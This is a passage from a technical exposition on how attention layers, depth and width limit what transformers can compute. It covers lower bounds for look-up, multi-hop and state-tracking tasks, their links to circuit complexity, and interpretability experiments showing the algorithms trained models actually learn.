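Peng and colleagues also proved an average-case bound. Let *R* = *n* log2 *n* − *H*(*d* + 1)*p* be the number of bits by which Faye's message falls short. If the functions are random, the layer gives a wrong answer with probability at least

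*R* / (3*n* log2 *n*).

This is because her message contains on average at most log2 *n* − *R*/*n* bits about the entry that Xavier needs. Fano's inequality, a standard result that relates missing information to unavoidable errors, converts the missing *R*/*n* bits into this error rate. With 16 bits per number, the 12-head layer has an error rate of at least 14% at *n* = 2,000 and 30% at *n* = 10,000. If a network with layers of this size answers 90% of random prompts correctly at *n* = 2,000, it must have used more than one of its attention layers. The prompts must be random because a predictable list of professions takes fewer bits to send.

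The formula never gives an error above one third, however long the lists are, but real layers probably do much worse. As Peng and colleagues point out, such bounds let the sender encode her data however she likes, whereas attention can only compute weighted sums of values. This is one reason trained networks can fail long before the theorems guarantee failure.

A single look-up can be just as hard if the last token of the question doesn't identify what to look up. Suppose a prompt lists birthplaces and ends with "where was Einstein born?", and the model must give the answer at the question mark. The query vector there comes only from the question mark and its position, so it doesn't depend on whose birthplace the user wants.

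The communication arguments above need a limit on precision. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) proves that even with exact real numbers, one layer cannot compose functions unless its width or the number of units in its feed-forward part grows at least as fast as some fixed power of *n*. Because the result is asymptotic, it gives no threshold for a particular layer.

### Counting heads

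Counting only heads also avoids assumptions about precision. Rajaraman, Sundaram and Tesfaye (2026), in *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention*, proved that one layer with *k* heads cannot compute the parity of *k* + 1 bits, whatever its width and precision, and that *k* heads are enough for *k* bits. Their layer has no feed-forward part. It adds up the heads' outputs and chooses between 0 and 1 by comparing two scores.

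The difference between the two scores is a sum of *k* fractions, one for each head. Every numerator and denominator is a sum of terms that each depend on at most one input bit. The denominators are positive, so multiplying the difference by all of them does not change its sign. The result is a sum of products of *k* such terms, so each product depends on at most *k* of the *k* + 1 bits.

We can add up this expression over all inputs, with a minus sign for each input of odd parity. The total is zero because each product cancels out: flipping a bit that the product doesn't depend on reverses the input's sign but leaves the product's value unchanged. But if the layer computed parity correctly, no signed contribution would be negative and those from odd inputs would be positive, so the total could not be zero.

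A 12-head layer of this kind therefore fails on 13 bits. Since 13 bits have only 8,192 possible values, a tester could check every input instead of estimating an error rate. If a network made of such layers passed, at least two of them must have moved information between positions. *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026) gives the same number of heads for parity. It also gives exact head counts for every function that depends only on how many input bits are 1, with proofs checked by the computer program Lean.

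The result is weaker for an ordinary transformer layer, however, because it also has a feed-forward part. *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* (2026) allows a rational function, meaning a ratio of two polynomials, to process the heads' output. If the function has degree at most *q*, computing the parity of *n* bits requires the number of heads times *q* to be at least *n*/4. With 12 heads and degree 10, the bound rules out computing parity only for inputs longer than 480 bits. Standard feed-forward parts are not rational functions, so neither theorem applies directly to a layer of a commercial model.

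Rajaraman and colleagues' method also shows that one layer with *k* heads cannot do *k* + 1 induction look-ups in a row. For a single look-up, which is the plain induction task, this result implies only that the layer needs at least one head. The limit for that task comes from the INDEX argument.

### Searching a graph

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) applies the INDEX argument to depth-first search, which explores a network by following edges to unvisited nodes and turning back at dead ends. The prompt lists each edge as a source node followed by a target node, and the transformer writes out the search one node at a time. To choose a first step, it has to find an edge that starts at the current node and output that edge's target, which is again the induction task.

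In the proof, each edge carries one of Alice's bits, encoded in the choice of target node. Bob marks the edge he wants by changing its source to the current node. One layer therefore needs heads × width × precision to grow in proportion to the number of edges, which is of order *N*² for a dense graph with *N* nodes. The 49,920 bits Alice can send through the 12-head layer would be too few beyond about 50,000 edges, and the construction fits that many edges onto 673 nodes.

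Two layers need only order *N* log *N* for the whole search, which is close to the minimum, because recording which nodes the search has visited takes *N* bits. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, the first layer copies each token to the next position, so every target's position also holds its source. The second layer then matches sources against the current node, with one head for moving forward and another for turning back. They proved that gradient descent can learn the second layer's attention patterns, but they built the first layer by hand, so their result does not show that training on graph search alone would produce the previous-token step.

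## Following a chain of references and the number of layers

Many questions take several look-ups in a row. A contract, for example, may define one term using a second, which an earlier clause defines using a third. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, studied a simplified version called the *k-hop task*. One hop is the induction task of finding the last earlier occurrence of the current token and moving to the token after it. The next hop starts from that position and again uses only the text before it.

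Take the string d e c d b c a b a and start from the final a:

1. The last earlier a is the seventh token, so the first hop leads to the eighth, b.
2. The last b before that is the fifth token, so the second hop leads to the sixth, c.
3. The last c before that is the third token, so the third hop leads to the fourth, d.
4. The last d before that is the first token, so the fourth hop leads to the second, e.

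The 4-hop answer is therefore e. If the first layer gives each position the token before it and each later layer does one hop, *k* hops would take *k* + 1 layers.

### Pointer doubling

A transformer can use far fewer layers because it processes all positions in parallel. In the construction by Sanford and colleagues, the first two layers form an induction circuit that runs at every position, so each position gets a pointer one hop back. In the example, position 9 points to 8, 8 to 6, 6 to 4, and 4 to 2.

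In the third layer, each position follows its pointer and copies the pointer stored there. Position 9 copies a pointer to 6 from position 8, so it now points two hops back. In the same layer, position 6 copies a pointer to 2 from position 4. In the fourth layer, position 9 copies that pointer to 2 from position 6, which completes four hops. Each further layer doubles the distance again.

If *k* is not a power of two, each position also carries a second pointer and extends it only in the layers that match a 1 in the binary form of *k*. For 13 hops, these extensions are 1, 4 and 8 hops long. The task takes ⌊log2 *k*⌋ + 2 layers, with one head per layer, a constant width and about log *n* bits of precision. A chain of 1,000 hops needs only 11 layers, so an overseer who assumed one sequential step per hop could overestimate the number of sequential steps inside the network by a factor of almost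 a hundred.

### The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture

Whether some other method needs fewer layers depends on a conjecture about computer clusters. Suppose the edges of a graph are spread across many machines, each with room for only a small part of the graph. In each round, a machine can do any computation on the data it holds, then send and receive as much as fits in its memory. The graph is either one ring or two separate rings of half the size, and the machines have to determine which. Every node has two neighbours in both cases, so a small piece of the graph looks the same either way. Pointer doubling solves this in a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of nodes. The *one-versus-two-cycle conjecture* is that no method is faster by more than a constant factor.

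Sanford and colleagues proved that such a cluster can simulate a transformer in a constant number of rounds per layer. The cluster uses one machine for each token, one for each pair of tokens, and further machines to compute the attention sums. They also translated the ring problem into a *k*-hop text. Each of the *k* edges becomes a block of nine tokens in which two hops lead from one end of the edge to the other. The text repeats the list of blocks *k*/2 times, so the next edge always appears earlier in the text. After *k* hops, the chain has taken *k*/2 steps around its ring and returns to its start only if there are two rings. A narrow transformer that solved the *k*-hop task with far fewer than log *k* layers would therefore refute the conjecture.

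This conditional bound is hard to use in a certificate even if the conjecture is true, because it gives the number of layers only up to an unspecified constant and covers only networks whose number of heads times width grows more slowly than *k*. Proving the conjecture would also be a major result. *Simulations between Strongly Sublinear MPC and Node-Capacitated Clique* (2025) explains that if any problem in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time, needs more than a constant number of rounds on such a cluster, then P is larger than NC1, which nobody had proved when the paper appeared.

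### Recurrent networks

One bound for recurrent networks does not depend on a conjecture. Each layer of a recurrent network processes the text from left to right, while the chain runs from right to left. One pass can therefore extend the chain by only about one hop, unless the network has stored much of the earlier text. Sanford and colleagues proved that a recurrent network needs either at least *k* layers or a state of order *n*/*k*^6 bits in each layer. They proved similar bounds for two substitutes for softmax attention that take less computation, one that approximates the attention weights and one that lets most positions attend only to their neighbours. An auditor who applied the log2 *k* formula to a model with such attention could badly underestimate the number of layers the model needs.

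The factor *k*^6 makes this bound weak in practice. At 16 hops it is about 17 million, so the bound requires less than one bit of state on any text shorter than 17 million tokens. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves a bound with a much smaller factor, *L*³. A state-space model with *L* layers that composes *L* + 3 functions must have *d*²*p* at least of order *N*/*L*³, where *N* measures the size of the functions. This holds even if the model errs with probability up to one third.

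### What trained transformers did

To see whether training finds the doubling method, Sanford and colleagues trained small transformers with two to six layers on strings of about 100 tokens from a four-letter alphabet. Each model had to handle every *k* from 0 to 16, with the first token specifying *k*. The main models had four heads per layer and a width of 128. The table compares the longest chains the models learned to follow with the longest the construction can follow.

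| Layers | Largest *k* in the construction | Largest *k* with few errors after training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 15 | 8 |
| 6 | 31 | 16 (the largest tested) |

The longest chain the trained models could follow doubled with each added layer, as in the construction, but from three layers on it was only a little over half the construction's maximum. Doubling both the width and the number of heads helped about as much as adding one layer.

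The six-layer model followed chains of 16 hops. If each layer extended the chain by at most one hop, six layers could follow at most six hops. The model's behaviour alone therefore rules out any algorithm limited to one hop per layer, without relying on a conjecture.

However, the model's behaviour does not show that it used pointer doubling. A string of 100 letters from a four-letter alphabet contains at most 200 bits, and each position in these models had 128 numbers, so one position could in principle collect the whole string and the feed-forward part could then compute the hops. Sanford and colleagues suspect that something like this helped the shallower models, which did better on long chains than their depth would suggest. With four layers, the error rate at 16 hops was 61%, compared with 75% for random guessing among four letters.

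To find the algorithm, the researchers measured how closely each head's attention matched a jump of exactly *j* hops, for different values of *j*. In the six-layer model on the 16-hop task, one head in the first layer attended to the previous token. Heads in layers two to six matched jumps of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 8 hops, where the construction has 1, 1, 2, 4 and 8. The four-layer model showed jumps of 1, 1 and 2 on the 4-hop task, as in the construction. On the 16-hop task, which it could not do, no clear pattern appeared after its second layer. This is good evidence for doubling, but it is correlational, since the network may not use the information a head attends to.

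The amount of training data also affected how models followed the chain. A six-layer model trained on only 1,000 strings handled 3-hop chains much better than a four-layer model did, and its attention patterns suggest that it took the hops one at a time, in layers four, five and six. Six layers are enough for this method with three hops but not with 16. A tester therefore has to use chains with more hops than the network has layers to rule out the step-by-step method.

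Depth here means the number of times the network applies a layer. *Looped* transformers run the same layers repeatedly, so a model with few distinct layers can still be deep. *Reproducing Recurrent Transformers* (2026) tested such models on 32-hop chains in strings of 256 tokens. In a single training run, they clearly beat shallow ordinary transformers. The paper treats this as a test of behaviour and makes no claim about the mechanism.

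### Several layers without a conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proved the unconditional bound mentioned earlier for causally masked transformers, also called *decoders*. It was the first unconditional bound for several softmax layers, and it uses a different task, *L-step composition*.

In a two-step example, a text first lists who is on duty in each department on each weekday, then which department each employee belongs to. It ends with an employee's name and a weekday. The network must output who is on duty that day in that employee's department. A three-layer decoder can do this easily, because the last position can read the name in the first layer, the department in the second and the answer in the third. In general, *L* steps take *L* + 1 layers with one head each. Each further step adds a larger table at the front of the text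 and another item to the query at the end.

Pointer doubling doesn't help here. It works in the *k*-hop task because every pointer depends only on earlier text, so all positions can prepare their pointers in advance. In the duty example, the employee's position could find the department early, but causal masking blocks access to the weekday, which comes later. It would have to fetch the duty list for every possible weekday, and the theorem's version of the task has far too many "weekdays" for that. Without causal masking, the first layer could send the query to all positions, and about 2 log2 *L* + 1 layers would be enough. Prompt order therefore affects how much depth a decoder needs, and a tester who wants to force sequential steps should put the query last.

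To prove that *L* layers are too few, Chen and colleagues model the decoder as a line of players, each holding one part of the text. Each round stands for one layer. In a round, a player can question everyone who holds earlier text, and each replies with at most 2*Hdp* bits for every token the questioner holds, which is enough for the partial sums that attention needs. The players who reply then forget the question, because causal masking stops later tokens from changing the vectors at earlier positions. After *L* rounds, the last player in the line must give the answer.

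The proof follows what the later players cannot know. After each round, it finds a large set of possible earlier tables that would all have produced the same replies. Each reply can shrink this set only by a limited factor, and forgetfulness means that earlier questions from later players cannot have influenced it. After *L* rounds, the last player still cannot distinguish between many versions of the largest table, and some of these versions require different answers. The network must therefore get at least one text wrong. The theorem states that an *L*-layer decoder cannot solve the task on texts of *n* tokens if

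*Hdp* ≤ *n*^(2^(−4*L*)).

### How long the text would have to be

A layer of GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 heads of dimension 64. With 16-bit numbers, *Hdp* is 12,288. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256, so the theorem applies only if *n* is at least 12,288^256, or about 10^1047 tokens. For all 12 layers of GPT-2 small, the required number of tokens has more than 10^15 digits.

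The theorem excludes little even among smaller networks. At a million tokens, *n*^(1/256) is about 1.06, so it excludes only two-layer networks with *Hdp* = 1, meaning a single head that carries a single one-bit number.

These lengths come from the method of proof, and real networks probably fail at much shorter ones. The proof needs each table to be vastly larger than the ones after it, so that most of it remains unknown after all the replies. The required powers grow about eightfold with each added layer. Chen and colleagues also rounded generously when they stated the theorem. The table sizes in their proof give about 10^593 tokens for two layers of this width, which is shorter but still far too long to be useful to an auditor. For one layer of this width, the stated condition requires 10^65 tokens, while the direct counting argument for combining two facts gave a threshold of about 1,200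 facts per list.

The minimum width that two layers need is unknown. A width of roughly *n* is always enough, because one position could then collect the entire text, so the minimum lies between *n*^(1/256) and *n*. A proof that it is close to √*n* would lower the threshold for GPT-2's width to about 150 million tokens, ignoring constants.

Later papers have extended the theorem but have not brought the threshold closer to real text lengths. In *Separating quantum circuits from classical LLMs* (August 2026), Arunachalam, Dutt and colleagues used it to find a task that a shallow quantum circuit can do and a small constant-depth decoder cannot. Their task is more general than the original, but they describe their bound as polynomially weaker. *Indexing* (2026) proves bounds for several layers with unlimited precision, but only for recurrent networks, state-space models and masked transformers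 with linear attention. Whether such bounds hold for softmax attention remains open. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) points out that the theorem of Chen and colleagues concerns functions with two arguments, so it does not cover plain *k*-hop questions. It proves a depth bound for those questions, but only under restrictions on the attention patterns.

The available theorems that apply at realistic text lengths concern single layers. For example, Rajaraman and colleagues' bound on the number of heads needed for successive look-ups already applies to strings of 4*k* + 3 tokens, where *k* is the number of heads (51 tokens for 12 heads), but only when there is no feed-forward part.

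### Transformers without causal masking

*Encoders* are transformers in which every position can attend to the whole text. The forgetful players do not model an encoder, because an earlier position can store information from a later one. A comparable bound for encoders would also settle open questions about circuits.

The circuits consist of *symmetric gates*, whose output depends only on how many of their inputs are 1. AND, OR, MAJORITY and parity gates are symmetric. Chen and colleagues showed that an encoder can simulate such a circuit. Attention heads fetch the input bits of each gate, a further step adds them up, and a lookup table turns the count into the gate's output. Each level of the circuit takes six layers. If the circuit has *s* wires, the encoder needs *Hdp* of order (*s*/*n*)².

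Suppose someone proved that 18-layer encoders need *Hdp* of at least *n*^ε for some task, with ε a positive constant. Then any three-level symmetric circuit for the task would need at least about *n*^(1 + ε/2) wires, because an 18-layer encoder could imitate a smaller circuit with *Hdp* below *n*^ε. Chen and colleagues noted in 2024 that nobody could rule out even three-level symmetric circuits whose number of wires grows in proportion to *n*.

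Starting from circuit theorems does not work yet either. A threshold circuit needs at least about *n*² wires to simulate one attention layer, so only a circuit bound above *n*² would imply anything about encoders. The best bounds Chen and colleagues could cite for threshold circuits of depth *D* have the form *n*^(1 + *c*^(−*D*)) with *c* > 1, which is barely more than *n* for deep circuits.

For a causal language model, the main obstacle to an unconditional certificate is the size of the numbers, which a sharper version of the existing argument might reduce. For encoders such as BERT, an older Google model for text understanding, even a weak asymptotic bound for many layers would require a new result about circuits.

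Such a result is closer than it was in 2024. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. This long-standing conjecture implies that polynomial-size circuits of addition and multiplication gates cannot compute the permanent of a matrix. A day later, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had never expected any lower bound above 2 to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. Both results are about arithmetic, so neither directly constrains circuits of symmetric gates.

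A step in the matrix multiplication proof comes closer. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this step contains the first superlinear lower bound on Boolean circuits for a problem of its kind, deciding whether all *n* items in a list are different. The bound grows as *n* times a power of log *n*. OpenAI's proof concerns tensor networks, and *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) supplied a computer-checked translation to circuits of two-input gates.

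This bound carries over to symmetric circuits. Two-input gates can replace a symmetric gate with *w* inputs by counting the ones among the inputs and looking up the output for that count, which takes a number of gates proportional to *w*. A symmetric circuit with *s* wires therefore becomes a two-input circuit of size proportional to *s*, so a superlinear lower bound on two-input gates implies one on wires in symmetric circuits of any depth. This rules out linear-size circuits, which nobody could do in 2024. The bound is still far below the *n*^(1 + ε/2) wires that an encoder bound would imply, and further below the *n*² that a circuit bound would need to reach to constrain encoders. Go Check Yourself lists the exact power of log *n* as an open question.

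## Tracking a shuffled order

Tracking shuffled objects also seems to need more depth as the text gets longer, and this task is closely tied to whether TC0 and NC1 differ. Suppose five objects start in the order A B C D E. The first instruction swaps the objects in places 1 and 4, which gives D B C A E. The second moves the object in place 3 to the end, which gives D B A E C. The same two instructions in the opposite order give E B D A C. The network reads a long list of such instructions and must give the current order after each one.

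Each instruction is a *permutation*, one of the 120 ways to rearrange five places. Carrying out two permutations in turn has the same effect as a single permutation, called their *product*, so the task is to compute a running product. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) uses this task as a model of *state tracking*, which also includes following the events of a story, the moves of a game or the variables in a program.

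A recurrent network needs only about seven bits to store the current order and can update it at each token, so memory is not the obstacle. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it cannot use a separate layer for each instruction in a long list.

### A tree of partial products

A transformer can save layers by multiplying neighbouring permutations without first computing the order they act on. After the first layer, each position holds the product of the last two permutations. In the second layer, each position multiplies its product by the one stored two positions earlier, so the result covers four permutations. Each further layer doubles that number, as in pointer doubling, so seven layers are enough for 100 permutations. This method, called an *associative scan*, works because regrouping the permutations does not change their product, although reordering them can.

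*Sequential-Parallel Duality in Prefix-Scannable Models* (Yau, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that uses fewer multiplications. One pass up a binary tree multiplies neighbouring blocks, and a second pass back down gives each position the product of everything before it. This takes about twice as many rounds, but the number of multiplications grows in proportion to *n* instead of *n* log *n*.

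*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) proved that transformers can simulate any machine with finitely many states in this way. The depth grows as the logarithm of the text length, and the width grows at most as the square of the number of states. The early layers hold the effects of stretches of text, not the states, so the current order at position 50 does not appear until the sixth layer.

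### Shortcuts for three and four objects

Some tracking tasks need only a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. For parity, attention can average the bits so far. That average and the position together give the number of ones, and the feed-forward part can determine whether that number is odd.

Tracking three shuffled objects takes slightly more work. Every permutation of three places is a rotation by zero, one or two places, with or without a flip before it. Rotating and then flipping is the same as flipping and then rotating the other way, so we can move all the flips to the front of the list if we reverse each rotation once for every flip that came after it. The final order then depends only on whether the number of flips is odd and on the sum of the rotations modulo 3, where a rotation counts as negative if an odd number of flips came after it. One layer can compute the running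 parity of the flips, and the next can add up the rotations with the right signs.

A *group* of permutations is a set that contains the product of any two members and the permutation that undoes each member. S3, S4 and S5 are the groups of all permutations of three, four and five objects. A4 and A5 contain only the *even* permutations, which can be made with an even number of swaps. A group is *solvable* if it breaks down into stages within which order does not matter, like the flips and rotations above. S3 and S4 are solvable, but A5 and S5 are not.

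Liu and colleagues proved that a fixed depth is enough for every solvable group. They used the Krohn-Rhodes theorem of 1965, which in the solvable case breaks a finite-state machine down into counters and simple memory units. But this depth can be large. Their general construction for a machine with *q* states has depth of order *q*² log *q*, which is in the thousands for the 24 orders of four objects, ignoring constants. The scan needs only 17 layers for 100,000 instructions.

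### Barrington's theorem

With five objects, tracking a shuffle is as hard as evaluating logical formulas. David Barrington proved this in 1986 by turning formulas into lists of permutations. Let *a* move the objects around the places 1→2→3→4→5→1, and let *b* move them around 1→3→5→4→2→1. If we do *a*, then *b*, then undo *a*, then undo *b*, the object that started in place 1 goes to place 2, back to 1, to 5 and finally to 3.

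Suppose we perform *a* and its undoing only if one statement is true, and *b* and its undoing only if another is true. If the first statement is false, only *b* and its undoing remain, and they cancel. If the second is false, *a* and its undoing cancel. The objects therefore move only if both statements are true, so the four steps compute AND. To compute NOT, we add one step that undoes the result for "true", which leaves the objects in place for "true" and moves them for "false". AND and NOT are enough to build any formula.

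The result of the four steps is again a cycle through all five places, so after relabelling it can serve as *a* or *b* in a larger formula. Each level of AND multiplies the length of the list by four, so a formula with ten levels becomes at most 4^10, or about a million, permutations. A formula whose depth is proportional to log *n* becomes a list of polynomial length, so the tracking task is *complete* for NC1. This means that a constant-depth method for tracking would give one for every problem in NC1. Following a single object is just as hard, because object 1's final place is enough to determine the formula's value.

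The construction fails for solvable groups. With three objects, the four-step pattern always produces a rotation or no change. The order of two rotations doesn't matter, so applying the pattern to them changes nothing, and the construction can't encode the formula's second level. With four objects, it fails at the third level. In A5, the pattern can produce every member of the group, so the nesting can continue indefinitely.

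Liu and colleagues used Barrington's theorem to show that, unless TC0 = NC1, no transformer with fixed depth, polynomial width and a number of bits proportional to log *n* can track a non-solvable group such as A5 at every length *n*.

### The standing of the conjecture

Nobody appears to have separated TC0 from NC1 as of late November 2026. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026), published that month, says that proving super-polynomial lower bounds even for threshold circuits of depth two would settle a major open problem. Separating TC0 from NC1 would prove such a bound, because it would mean that polynomial-size threshold circuits of any constant depth, including two, cannot solve some problem in NC1. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI had released by October 7. It includes new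 bounds for circuits of depth three, but no title indicating this separation.

The proof of VP ≠ VNP does not help directly because, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, it provides no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. But the situation is changing quickly. The day after that post, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off, and that he also expected surprising new algorithms. If the conjecture turns out to be false, as the exponential time hypothesis did and as is still possible here, every group would have a constant-depth solution.

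### What the bound rules out

Suppose a 12-layer model reliably tracks five objects through 100 shuffles. As with the *k*-hop task, this rules out a method that applies one shuffle per layer, whether or not the conjecture is true. Applying nine shuffles per layer would be enough, but a plain lookup table for nine shuffles would need 120^9 entries, or about 5 × 10^18.

The conditional bound also implies that the model cannot belong to any family of exact solutions that use the same depth at every length. We learn little about the model itself from this, because an associative scan with 12 layers can handle up to 4,096 shuffles.

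The bound still applies to networks that make some errors, because a tester can disguise any list of shuffles as a random one. Between each pair of neighbouring shuffles, the tester inserts a random shuffle and then its inverse, and adds one more random shuffle at the end. The tester then merges each inserted shuffle with the original next to it. The new list has the same length and looks completely random, but its product is the original product followed by the last random shuffle, which the tester can undo. If a network is right on 60% of random lists, a majority vote over enough disguises of any given list gives the right answer for that list. The disguising and voting add only constant depth. So under the conjecture, no family of fixed-depth networks can be right on 60% of random lists at every length.

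A fixed-depth network can still compute part of the answer. For example, it can count the odd permutations in the sequence to work out whether the total permutation is odd or even, which narrows the 120 possible orders to 60.

### Trained transformers find short routes

Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 state-tracking tasks with 100 steps each. For every task with finitely many states, including A5 and S5, the best of 20 runs reached over 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. More complex groups needed deeper networks. None of the networks had enough layers to take the steps one at a time, and the training data covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

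The solutions generalized poorly. On parity, accuracy fell when the strings had a different share of ones than in training, and it dropped sharply on longer strings, while an LSTM's accuracy stayed perfect. Liu and colleagues suggest that the transformers count the ones and then determine whether the count is odd or even, which fails for counts they rarely saw in training.

In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness after a different kind of training. They taught transformers to write out every intermediate state, then gradually removed the written states until the models answered directly. As they removed more states, accuracy on inputs from a different distribution got worse. At a fixed number of parameters, this training worked better with wide models than with deep ones, which counts against the idea that each written step becomes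 a layer.

### Two scans for the same task

To find out which algorithm such models use, Li and colleagues trained language models on a million lists of 100 permutations from S3 or S5. Most of their experiments used Pythia-160M, a small language model already trained on text. They considered four candidate algorithms: one step per layer, a constant-depth shortcut, the associative scan, and a variant that computes parity first and then uses a scan for the rest. They predicted the results of two kinds of measurement for each candidate.

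Linear probes tested whether the current order could be read from each layer. If a model takes one step per layer, the number of positions at which a probe succeeds should grow by a fixed amount with each layer. If it uses a scan, that number should double with each layer, for example from 32 positions after five layers to 64 after six. In the trained models, probe accuracy grew roughly exponentially with depth.

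The other was *activation patching*, which replaces some of a network's internal values with values from a run on a different input. Li and colleagues took two lists that differed only in the first permutation. They ran the model on the second list but, at one layer, replaced the vectors at the first *t* positions with those from the first list. If the model then gave the first list's answer, these vectors still carried the information needed at the final position. In a scan, the effect of the first permutation spreads to later positions, so the stretch that has to be replaced doubles with each layer, as it did in the models.

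Some models also computed parity early. A linear probe could read it in the early to middle layers, and some attention heads there focused on odd permutations. When the two lists had different parities, patching the middle layers of these models gave predictions with the wrong parity, because the final position had already received the parity. In the other models, linear probes could read parity only in the final layer or not at all.

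The lower bound allows both algorithms, which do the same task. The order of the training data alone sometimes changed which one a model learned. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models mostly learned the plain scan if they had already trained on text, and the parity-first version if they had not. Li and colleagues could also push models towards the parity-first version by training them on parity first.

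The bound does not even explain why models use a scan. The conjecture rules out a constant-depth solution for S5, but S3 has one. Li and colleagues found the same two kinds of scan on both, and no evidence that models used the constant-depth solution on S3.

The two types did behave differently on lists longer than those in training. Parity-first models still got the parity right at lengths where they got the order wrong, whereas plain-scan models began getting both wrong at the same length. A tester could look for this difference from a model's outputs alone, but it is an empirical pattern in small models, not a theorem. Li and colleagues caution that their signatures are "necessary, but not sufficient" for the algorithms, and that the real mechanisms are probably more complex.

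### What a partial score shows

A network that fails to track the exact order can still track which class the order belongs to. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, trained small transformers with four layers and 3.16 million parameters to predict every running product in lists of 100 random group members. On A4, the 12 even permutations of four objects, one model gave the exact answer only 24.98% of the time at positions 17 to 100, but 99.96% of its answers were in the correct class out of three.

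Four objects can be split into two pairs in three ways: 12|34, 13|24 and 14|23. An even permutation of the objects moves these three pairings around a cycle by zero, one or two steps, and the number of steps determines its class. Four permutations leave the pairings in place: the one that changes nothing, and the three that make two separate swaps, such as 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. These four form a *subgroup*, a smaller group inside A4. Combining each of them with the same even permutation gives a *coset* of the subgroup, which also has four members and is one of the classes.

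Tracking the class only requires adding up steps modulo 3, so the order of the permutations doesn't matter. But if a network tracks only the class, and the four permutations in that class are equally likely, a guess among them is right a quarter of the time. With the class right 99.96% of the time, the expected accuracy is 0.9996/4 = 24.99%, almost exactly what Zhang and Li measured.

As a control, they trained the same architecture on C8, which amounts to addition modulo 8. Order never matters there, so every class has a single member, and the model was exactly right 99.26% of the time. The other groups also fit the prediction of one over the class size:

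| Group in Zhang and Li | Members | Class size | Predicted accuracy within the class | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 6 | 3 | 33.3% | 33.3–33.4% |
| A4 | 12 | 4 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| SL(2,3), a group of matrices | 24 | 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| S4 | 24 | 12 | 8.3% | 8.3–8.4% |
| S5 | 120 | 60 | 1.7% | 1.7% |

In each case, the class is all that one can always determine about the product without knowing the permutations' order. Swapping two neighbouring permutations in the list can change the product, but never its class. Zhang and Li proved that on long random lists, the best possible accuracy without order information approaches one over the class size. This accuracy is already close to its limit at the 17th permutation, where their formula puts it below 25.7% for A4. When they shuffled the earlier part of a list, the models' predictions at later positions barely changed.

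An accuracy of 25% alone would not prove any of this, because a network could also track the exact state on a quarter of the lists and guess on the rest. The wrong answers distinguish the two cases: on A4, almost all of them fell in the right class, and the model spread its probability almost evenly over the four members. A tester who sees only outputs can therefore learn which distinctions the network fails to express. The network might still hold the missing information internally. Linear probes for the exact member stayed near chance, but the GRU copying experiments showed that a linear probe can miss information that is present.

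The lower bound does not explain these failures. A4 and S4 are solvable, so a constant-depth solution exists, but longer training did not produce it. In one run, Zhang and Li trained a model on S4 for five million updates. It tracked the exact state for only the first nine permutations, while a four-layer scan could reach 16. Over positions 17 to 100, the model predicted the parity correctly 99.67% of the time. In those cases, it predicted the exact state 8.28% of the time, close to the one in twelve expected from guessing among the 12 states with that parity.

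In another setup, a three-layer transformer on S4 that received only odd permutations as input learned six classes of four permutations each instead of the two parity classes. Unlike parity, these finer classes depend on the order of the list. Architecture and task therefore do not determine which partial solution a network learns.

### Following two objects out of five

A5 has no useful classes of the kind the transformers learned, and the transformers' accuracy on it stayed at chance, about one in sixty. Zhang and Li trained three LSTMs and three GRUs on A5. All six first found a different partial solution, which was right about a third of the time, and later reached near-exact tracking.

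At this stage the networks had in effect learned to follow two of the five objects. Two objects can occupy 20 pairs of places, and each pair leaves three even arrangements of the other objects. These sets of three are also cosets. A network can compute the two objects' new places from their current places and the next permutation.

This kind of summary does not work in a scan. Suppose one block of permutations moves objects 1 and 2 to places 3 and 4. We then need to know what the next block does to places 3 and 4, but that block's summary records only what it does to places 1 and 2. Zhang and Li proved that if the summaries of any two blocks determine the summary of their product, the classes must come from a *normal* subgroup, and A5 has only the trivial ones. In their survey of standard transformers, they found only classes from normal subgroups, but they do not claim that the architecture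 rules out others.

Not all recurrent networks have to work step by step either. Yau and colleagues showed that a scan can compute the states of many newer designs, including Mamba. Zhang and Li trained three two-layer Mamba-2 models on each of the groups A4 and S4. On each group, two of the three got stuck at the same accuracy within the class as the transformers.

Zhang and Li tested whether the LSTMs and GRUs used the positions of the two objects internally by copying parts of the state from a run on one list, the donor, into a run on another. They replaced only the few directions that best separated the 20 cosets, then let the network read the rest of the second list. Over the next 50 positions in that list, 90.0% to 99.9% of its predictions matched the donor's coset, updated by the permutations read after the replacement. When they replaced all the other directions instead, the network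 kept the original coset 89.1% to 99.9% of the time.

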